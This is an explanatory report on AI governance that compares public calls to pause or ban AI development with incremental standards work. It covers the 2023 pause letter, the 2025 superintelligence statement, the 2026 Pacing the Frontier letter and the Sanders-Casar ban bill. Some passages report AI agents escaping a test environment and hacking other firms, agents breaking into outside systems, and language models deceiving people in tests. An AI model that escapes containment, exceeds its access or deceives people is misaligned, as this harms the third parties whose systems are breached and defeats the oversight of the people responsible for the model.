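# Calls to pause or ban AI development and incremental rule-writing: how the two governance strategies differ and affect each other

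## What the two strategies are and how they can be compared

AI governance is the attempt to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Since ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public in late 2022, much of the debate in the field has been about two strategies. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians publicly demand that developers stop work on the most powerful systems, for a set time or until there is good evidence that the work is safe. Others, usually less visible, work in standards committees and government offices, writing detailed rules on how developers should test, document and supervise what they build.

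One organisation can pursue both strategies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the best-known call for a pause and published policy recommendations alongside it. But political attention is limited, and it is unclear whether calls to stop AI development make incremental rule-writing easier or harder.

### Terms

An open letter is a short public text that binds nobody; its force comes from what it demands and who signs it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that included GPT-4 when the letter appeared, just after OpenAI released it, but stopped including it long ago.

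The signatories were asking for a moratorium, or pause, which is a temporary halt to a defined activity, either voluntary or imposed by law. The activity differs between proposals. A bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) would place a moratorium on building new data centres, the large computing facilities on which AI companies depend. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passed AI legislation expressly ending it. The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 meant a freeze on state AI laws rather than on AI itself.

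A conditional prohibition is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions are met. The standard example is an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories want no such system developed until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. If nobody acts, a fixed-length pause, such as one of six months, ends and work resumes, whereas a conditional prohibition continues until someone shows that the conditions hold.

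In rule-writing, a technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that specifies how a product or process should be built, tested or managed. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) helps an organisation set up a management system for its AI work. The formal definition in Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an international vocabulary of technical terms, also requires consensus, which is much of the reason standards appear slowly.

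A code of practice sets out how companies can meet a legal duty, and companies can choose whether to sign it. The European Commission has endorsed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

### Instrument and demand

Discussions of the two strategies often conflate the method people use with what they demand. The method may be publishing a letter or taking a text through a committee, and the demand may be that developers stop or that they follow rules as they proceed. Either method can be used to make either demand.

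In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with a much milder demand than the 2023 letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing is the 2026 term for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, including the ability to slow it. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

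The demand for a halt has entered the legislative process. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a review process in place. Like other bills, it goes through committee. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate version is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

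| | Demand: stop | Demand: proceed under rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrument: public letter** | The 2023 letter: pause training above GPT-4 for at least six months | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026): develop the tools to control the speed of frontier AI |
| **Instrument: committee process** | The Sanders-Casar bill (2026): ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until rules exist | European standards for high-risk AI systems: conditions a provider can follow to show compliance with the AI Act |

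The table sorts each text by its main demand, which hides some overlap between the two strategies. The 2023 letter also called for new regulatory authorities, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Supporters of incremental rule-writing could also have proposed most of these measures. The Sanders-Casar bill provides for both a halt and a regulator whose rules would end part of the halt.

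Conditional prohibitions are the hardest to classify. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, told Hardin's organisation that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, because any ban with conditions for lifting it is also a rule about when development may proceed. But the harder the conditions are to meet, the more the proposal resembles a ban in practice, and "broad scientific consensus" could be very hard to reach.

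People who want more caution are not the only ones who use open letters. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes one dated 24 July 2026, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, 235 companies defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on such models. OpenAI added its name to that letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two letters' demands do not strictly contradict each other, but they would move government policy in different directions.

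### Five questions for comparing them

The instruments differ in who is asked to act, how fast people can produce the text, how precise it is, who takes part, and what happens to someone who ignores it. The comparison below is between a typical letter and a typical standard, with the 2023 letter and the European AI standards as the main cases.

The 2023 open letter called on "all AI labs" to pause, and on governments to step in if the labs did not act quickly. It asked for a pause that included all key actors, which no single company could have delivered. A company that stopped alone would only have fallen behind. A standard, by contrast, applies to the individual firm that makes or sells a product, and that firm can adopt it whatever its competitors do. This makes compliance much easier to begin, but a standard for single firms cannot by itself set the pace of a whole industry.

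Public calls can gather signatures within days, while standards can take years to develop. The 2023 letter is dated 22 March. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, and there were 27,565 by 5 May. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to a count that akrolsmir (2026) saved from the site. By comparison, an older planning sheet from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows up to three years for a standard on the default track and up to two on the accelerated one. The ISO guide to voting gives national standards bodies three months just to decide whether work on a proposed standard should begin.

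The European process has taken longer. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards organisations, set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the European Commission expects its first harmonised standards in 2026. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Drafting accounts for somewhat less than those five years, because the committee started work before the EU had adopted the AI Act. After a standard is published, the Commission must still review it before citing it.

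Letters are imprecise, partly by design. The 2023 letter applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but gave no measure of power, so a laboratory could not have worked out from it which training runs to cancel. Vague wording helps a letter attract signatories. In its FAQ on the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely. thezvi, who supports *Pacing the Frontier*, considers part of its wording deliberately ambiguous and thinks that was the right choice because it let people with quite different views of the danger sign.

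Standards have to be precise because engineers and auditors must be able to use them. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging and human oversight. Each cited standard will come with an annex that maps the legal requirements to its clauses. When Sanders and Casar turned the demand for a pause into a bill, they also needed a precise threshold. According to The Standard, the House bill's general threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, and the head of the new department would adjust it every year.

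The drawback of precise wording is that it becomes outdated. According to the AI Standards Hub, standards bodies generally review their standards at least once every five years, and the Hub singles out AI as a fast-changing field. The first GPT model was released less than five years before the 2023 letter, by which time GPT-4 was already out.

Letters are easy to sign and hard to police. The organisers choose whom to approach, and then anyone eligible can add a name. The Future of Life Institute admitted that some people had been falsely and maliciously added to its list before it was ready to publish, and it later tightened its checks. *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of frontier AI companies, and 267 of its first-day signatories stayed anonymous. Signatures therefore differ in what they show, since a chief scientist who signs by name puts a working relationship at some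 risk, while an anonymous signatory mostly adds to the count.

Standards committees admit experts through national standards bodies. JTC 21's experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and Commission officials attend as observers and counsellors but do not draft. At ISO, a new project needs a simple majority of the technical committee's participating members, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. In later ballots, two thirds of those members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against. Besides the votes, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", according to the ISO/IEC directives quoted in West's *Developing International Standards*.

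The biggest procedural difference between a letter and a standard is probably how each handles disagreement. People who disagree with a letter decline to sign, and the drafters carry on without them, whereas people who disagree with a draft standard stay in the committee, and the others have to deal with their objections. This makes standards slow, but a finished standard has already survived criticism from the people it will affect. They include the companies it is for, whose influence over the text is itself a concern.

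A company that ignores an open letter faces no penalty beyond bad publicity. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, a year after the 2023 letter, that the AI companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He leads the institute that organised the letter, so he had good reason to report any compliance.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can ignore one without breaking the law. But it then loses the presumption of conformity. The law presumes that a product which follows a cited harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so in a dispute public authorities have to disprove conformity. A provider without the presumption must show by other means that it satisfies the AI Act. The Commission describes the presumption as an advantage unique to harmonised standards, and codes of practice do not offer it. The pressure to follow a standard thus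 comes from the law behind it, and a standard with no such law relies on customers, insurers and competitors to make it worth adopting.

The same point applies to a demand for a halt. If the demand is made in a letter, people can ignore it without penalty. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, people who breached some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass.

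### Two kinds of success

No one complied with the 2023 letter, but its defenders would say that compliance is the wrong test. Whether or not they use the term, they are appealing to agenda setting, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as one that government must act on. Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, so a problem can be real and known to specialists for years without any minister having to take a position on it. A letter with famous signatories can change that by attracting press coverage, which leads journalists to ask politicians where they stand and makes it safer for those who already cared to speak.

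The organisers of the 2025 statement openly described part of this mechanism. They wrote in its introduction, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view and also know that the others hold it. A researcher who has kept quiet for fear of being the only one can then see that others agree.

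A letter can therefore succeed by changing what people discuss, but a standard can succeed only by changing what providers do. If JTC 21 publishes an excellent document on human oversight and no provider changes a product or procedure because of it, the work has failed, even if many people praise it. A standard may also work well when hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of it.

Agenda setting is a flawed measure of success because it is easy to claim. Aguirre pointed to a flurry of regulatory activity in the twelve months after the letter, including a US executive order, an international summit in the UK and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter, so the letter cannot have put that law on the agenda, though it may have affected the final negotiations.

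A shift in the agenda may also be due to events rather than letters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world might have to pace AI development. He said it after his company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other firms. Such an incident might have changed the conversation even without any letters. Crediting a letter with moving the agenda requires some evidence that officials took up the issue because of it, or at least sooner than they otherwise would have, and that evidence is much harder to find than a list of signatures.

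## The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

Much of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter concerns rules rather than the pause itself. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups that work on AI. The other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it.

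### What the letter asked for

The pause was to cover any system "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked what that meant, the institute referred to models "larger than GPT-4" and also suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run, which it said most researchers regarded as a good proxy for power. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected developers to improve their models in ways other than making them bigger. If Altman was right, a laboratory could have built something more powerful than GPT-4 without exceeding a limit on size.

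A limit on computation would have been easier to defend but hard to apply, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much it used for GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper that accompanied the letter, relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as the next closest model. If that estimate was roughly right, the pause would have affected the companies that had to agree to it very unequally. It would have bound OpenAI at once, while its competitors could have kept training larger models until they reached GPT-4's level.

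The letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months", a minimum with no end date. It also said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The policy paper goes further and describes the demand as a pause until laboratories have protocols that ensure their systems are safe. On that reading, the letter was closer to a conditional prohibition than its title suggests, and a company could not have known whether it could resume after six months or had to wait for the protocols. The institute conceded in the FAQ that the governance work would take longer than six months.

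The drafters wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would verify it. The policy paper, published three weeks later, partly addresses this. It assumes that governments can monitor computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because computing power is measurable and only a few firms supply the chips. Governments would monitor how data centres in their territory use their machines, and firmware in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. Most of these systems did not exist in spring 2023, and governments would have needed new rules to build them. Companies could have announced a pause immediately, but without such systems outsiders could hardly have checked it.

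Under the letter, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. It did not specify which governments, under what law, or how soon. The institute then wrote its policy paper for governments, but none of the paper's seven recommendations is a moratorium.

The letter also called on laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, audited and overseen by outside experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claimed ample legal precedent for this and cited the OECD AI Principles, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". But those principles are not binding law, and avoiding unreasonable risk is a much lower standard than proving safety beyond reasonable doubt. The letter had better support for outside review, quoting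 OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and adding that this point had come.

Developers were meanwhile to focus their research on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and to help policymakers "dramatically accelerate" the development of governance. The letter also called for new regulators, audits, liability and research funding, and for governments to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, promote watermarking, and fund institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption from AI. Most of its practical proposals therefore concern rule-writing, with the pause as a way to gain time for it.

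### The policy paper and later law

The institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* on 12 April 2023 and presented its advice as useful "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

| Recommendation | What governments would do | Model or precedent cited |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and certification | Require accredited outside auditors to certify general-purpose and other high-risk systems before release | Conformity assessments in the draft AI Act |
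| Computing power | Make access to large amounts of it conditional on a risk assessment, and make suppliers check their customers | US export licences for advanced chips |
| National AI agencies | Give an agency power to decide which systems it oversees, demand impact assessments and enforce its findings | A 2021 blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek |
| Liability | Hold developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable for harm, meaning without proof of fault | None |
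| Model leaks | Require a hidden mark in the model itself, so that its developer can trace a stolen copy | Watermarks in images and video |
| Safety research | Raise public funding, and reserve at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory for safety | Proposals for such laboratories in the UK and US |
| AI-generated content | Support standards for showing where content came from, make chatbots disclose what they are, and oblige AI systems to serve the user's interests | The draft AI Act and a Californian law of 2019 |

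Several of these proposals resemble the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024, but this is poor evidence that the letter or the paper influenced the law. The act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, and providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The institute had taken both ideas from the draft of the act. The paper also describes its recommendations as largely reflecting "a broader consensus among AI policy experts".

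The proposals that went beyond what legislators were already drafting are a fairer test of the paper's influence, and there is less evidence that these shaped the law. The final AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which fits the paper's recommendation that governments use computation to decide whom to supervise. But the paper cites a 2022 submission by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several staff of the AI company Anthropic that had already proposed government monitoring of computing power, so the idea had other advocates. The Act does not make access to computing power conditional on a risk assessment, hold developers strictly liable, or require a watermark in the model itself, although it does require providers to mark synthetic content.

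The paper is most critical of voluntary standards. It objects that organisations using the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, may "accept" the risks they create for society. The institute wanted the certificate to be a legal condition of release. It did not reject standards altogether, and noted that three international bodies, IEC, ISO and ITU, had responded to the call for a pause by describing how they could help.

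### Why people signed

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people wanted a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories directly. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

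Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Some also disagreed with what the letter said. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and many worried more about disinformation, fraud, job losses or the concentration of power in a few companies.

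They all believed that AI was developing too fast, and they hoped a public statement would influence developers, regulators and the public. Some wanted to help developers who felt trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Nearly everyone hoped to improve public understanding of AI. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

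The signatories interviewed also agreed that AI needed significant regulation, but disagreed on how much. Perilli asked for transparency rules, with powers to inspect training data and methods, but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 and wanted a permanent stop.

The study was a course project without peer review. Struckman and Kupiec give a total of more than 50,000 signatures, although the institute's own page for the letter shows only 31,810. About three quarters of those contacted did not contribute, and the signatories who agreed to talk may have been unusually thoughtful or ambivalent. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when it was already fairly obvious that no laboratory would pause, and people who had hoped for a pause in March might have been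 reluctant to admit it. Still, doubts about a pause are so widespread in the sample that hindsight probably does not explain them all.

### What happened in the following year

In mid-April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he also said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI, the letter's best-known target, was therefore literally doing what the drafters wanted, but it was between two large training runs rather than pausing. It had made no commitment and offered nothing for outsiders to verify. Altman agreed with parts of the letter, and Business Insider quotes him as saying that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between training and release.

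Other companies were catching up. Amazon had just presented its Titan models, Meyer wrote, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had reportedly founded an AI company and bought thousands of chips to build a language model. In June, OpenAI was still "nowhere close" to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), while Google was developing Gemini.

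By September the six months were over and no laboratory had paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* concluded that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, since the debate had deepened public unease and made it more normal to voice strong fears about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a strengthened draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. On the same page, however, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said, "No new laws have passed," and added that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

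In the year after the letter, political attention to AI grew much faster than binding obligations. President Biden's executive order told developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK summit, promising to cooperate on AI safety. But at the end of that year, Aguirre still described the most powerful systems as "largely ungoverned" and said companies had little or no legal liability when people misused their products.

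### How much of this the letter caused

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 about a week before the letter's date. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, but they signed this statement, which was easier for them because it did not ask anyone to stop. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and in November the UK held its AI safety summit.

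Any of these events could have caused some of the later ones. An official who took up AI safety in June 2023 might have been reacting to the pause letter, the extinction statement, or their own use of ChatGPT. The effects of the letter and the statement are especially hard to separate because the statement spread a similar worry only two months later, with signatures from the companies themselves, and the letter may have helped bring it about.

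The pause letter's best documented influence is on the European Parliament. On 17 April 2023, a group of members working on the AI Act (twelve, according to the Jerusalem Post) published their own open letter. They promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked President Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to hold a summit on very powerful AI. The promised rules mattered because the AI Act was designed around particular high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and a model that can do almost anything fits badly into such a scheme.

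The wording of the members' letter (European Parliament, 2023) supports a more modest claim than Meyer's description of it as partly inspired by the call for a pause. The members first say that the arrival of powerful AI and its rapid improvement had prompted them to reflect on their work, and only then that they "took note" of the institute's letter. Although they called that letter "unnecessarily alarmist", they used it to support a change to a law they were already writing. It is unclear whether they would have made the change anyway. The institute had worked on the AI Act before 2023 and had already published a definition of general-purpose AI, so its less visible lobbying may have contributed as much as the letter did.

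The evidence that the letter influenced UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is weaker. The Future of Life Institute says UNESCO used the letter to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. UNESCO's own statements could confirm or refute this, but the institute benefits from the claim, which also doesn't show that any state acted. The institute also wrote that the letter had added to momentum, and mentioned a request by the Center for AI and Digital Policy that the US Federal Trade Commission stop new GPT releases. The Center made that request in the same week as the letter, and its president signed the letter, but the request was probably already in preparation.

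The organisers' evidence for their larger claims, about the Senate hearings, the White House commitments, Biden's order and the UK summit, is that these events came after the letter. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate" and that politicians now felt comfortable asking questions. That may well be true, but he pointed to no senator who scheduled a hearing because of the letter, and the hearings also followed the most successful launch of an AI product up to that time. It seems likely that the letter made some of this happen sooner, since it gave journalists a concrete proposal to put to politicians and drew thousands of names within weeks, but the size of the effect is unknown.

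### How the organisers and critics judged it

Tegmark counted the letter as a success. In the same interview, he said that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, without being branded as Luddites. In March, the institute's FAQ had said the "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate. The two statements are compatible, since one can hope for something without expecting it, but Tegmark gave his account in September, when the letter had already achieved the goal he described. His account is more credible because many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring had described the same goal before the six months were up.

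Altman's complaint about technical nuance was fair with regard to the threshold. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the organisers of exaggerating what current systems could do. Marcus's disappointment is harder for the organisers to dismiss, because he shared their aims and judged the letter by the laws and disclosures that followed.

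The organisers' demands changed over the year. Tegmark told Albergotti that the US needed an AI regulator something like its drug regulator, and that safety standards would cause a pause because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. By then the institute was asking for licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe. Aguirre told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and placed more hope in the UK summit. In March 2024 he wrote that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside" and appealed to lawmakers, whereas the 2023 letter had appealed first to the laboratories.

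## Later calls: conditional bans, bills and requests for the means to slow down

Campaigners for a halt have mostly stopped asking laboratories to hold back voluntarily and now ask for laws. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition. No such system existed yet, so people could sign without objecting to any product on the market. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, from a bipartisan US coalition, repeated the demand in a longer list of principles.

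In the same month, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) published a draft of his data-centre moratorium bill that quotes the 2023 letter's call for a pause and the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition. This is stronger evidence of influence than most of what the organisers claimed for the 2023 letter, though it shows influence on one senator's staff rather than on Congress. According to the U.S. Senate text, Sanders introduced the finished bill on 25 March, and it went to the commerce committee.

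In September Sanders went further and proposed to ban superintelligence altogether. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill with a similar aim, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP and not the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

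The table gives the Sanders-Casar bill two rows because its ban and its pause cover different systems and end differently.

| Call | Addressee | Activity covered | Trigger | Condition for lifting | Signatories or sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None named | Developing superintelligence | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and many people from outside computer science |
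| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Lawmakers and AI companies | Developing superintelligence, among other things | None | Much the same as in the 2025 statement | Organisations and public figures from the US left and right |
| Data-centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Companies that build data centres | Building new AI data centres | Enactment | AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium | Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |
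| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | None; it asks for tools to control the speed of development | None | None needed | 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies on the first day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: the ban | Any person or company | Developing or deploying superintelligence | A system meets the definition | None; the ban is permanent | Sanders and Casar, with support from some AI company employees |
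| The same bill: the pause | Developers of advanced AI | Training or modifying systems above 10²⁵ operations, and deploying unreleased ones | Enactment | A new federal department has its staff and has set safety rules | As above |

### Tools before a pause

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories asked for the means to slow down AI development, which would not in themselves have stopped any training runs. A government would need these means before it could order a slowdown and expect anyone to comply. Officials would have to know who is training large models and on how many chips, and be able to prove to other governments that their own companies were obeying. Such a system takes years to build, so it makes sense to start before anyone agrees that a pause is necessary.

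The milder demand also widened the group of people who could sign. An employee who wants a pause now can sign because a pause would probably fail without verification. So can a colleague who expects to need a pause in a few years, or who only wants governments to have the option. Neither has to tell their employer to stop the work that pays their salary. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but endorsing the 2023 letter would have been very awkward for it because that letter used OpenAI's own model as the threshold.

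Some employees are willing to go much further than the letter. Cappelletti reports that current staff at AI companies have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Signing the letter commits nobody to a halt, since a company can support the development of pacing tools while training its next model. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that the signers would accept a halt.

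The July 2026 industry letter supporting open-weight models had the opposite aim to *Pacing the Frontier*, though the two conflict more in practice than in their wording. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run or retrain a copy, and a pacing agreement among laboratories cannot recall those copies. OpenAI supported both letters, so it may eventually have to choose between them.

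### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

The Sanders-Casar bill is the most ambitious of these proposals, and its effect depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Astra is a good test case for the definition because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across the board, according to Axios.

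The summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could easily be modified to reach that level.

Taken literally, this definition covers Astra and probably many older models. A system only has to equal humans on "a broad range" of tasks, which could be far fewer than most tasks. The summary also doesn't specify which humans. Chatbots already on sale can translate between dozens of languages, write working code and answer questions from medical and legal exams, and hardly any adult could do all of that as well. Astra might fall outside the definition if it had to match the best specialist in every field, but the wording doesn't require that.

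Brockman's remark makes the problem worse for the sponsors. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If he was using that definition, an AGI would easily meet the September summary's test for superintelligence.

The bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors almost certainly did not mean this to apply to products already on the market. The bill's separate pause on advanced systems would be pointless if the ban already covered them, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A court might read the definition narrowly for these reasons, but a developer facing up to 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that.

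The version introduced on 23 September is narrower. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains". An AI that only equals humans no longer qualifies, and "most domains" is a stricter test than "a broad range".

The second half of the definition, on AI that could disempower humanity, also changed. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, but the press release mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" was sensible, since critics could accuse an ordinary chatbot of undermining a government by spreading falsehoods.

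Under the new wording, Astra is a borderline case. The press release still gives no human benchmark, and it is somewhat unclear what regulators would have to count. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the test in the bill as "most domains or tasks". If tasks count separately, whether Astra meets the test depends on who draws up the list. Astra would be more likely to meet it if the list had a hundred kinds of text processing and one entry for running a company.

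Current models are more likely to violate another provision, highlighted by Casar, that bans systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to give "uplift" to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because researchers have already caught language models deceiving people in tests.

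Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release supports this objection, since the sponsors write in it that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses, and automate research to build smarter AI.

Casar might not regard this as a flaw. In the same release he says he wants to halt certain dangerous capabilities immediately, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he considers halting this one critical. The new department would also supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to keep selling a model by removing the capability. That could work for knowledge of pathogens,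 which developers can try to filter out of the training data. It is much less clear how a developer would remove the ability to deceive, since a model needs much of the same skill to write fiction or play a negotiator.

According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, and would bar companies from deploying unreleased ones. Astra could presumably stay on sale unchanged, but unless the final text makes an exception, OpenAI could not retrain it even to repair a safety flaw. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is below most outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the freeze would also cover models well behind the frontier.

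### From announcement to committee

According to The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, followed the next day. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, evidently confusing the announcement with the introduction. A release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The gap between announcement and introduction also explains why reports from early September use the broader definition.

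The sponsors presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In the September release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. The announcement followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems.

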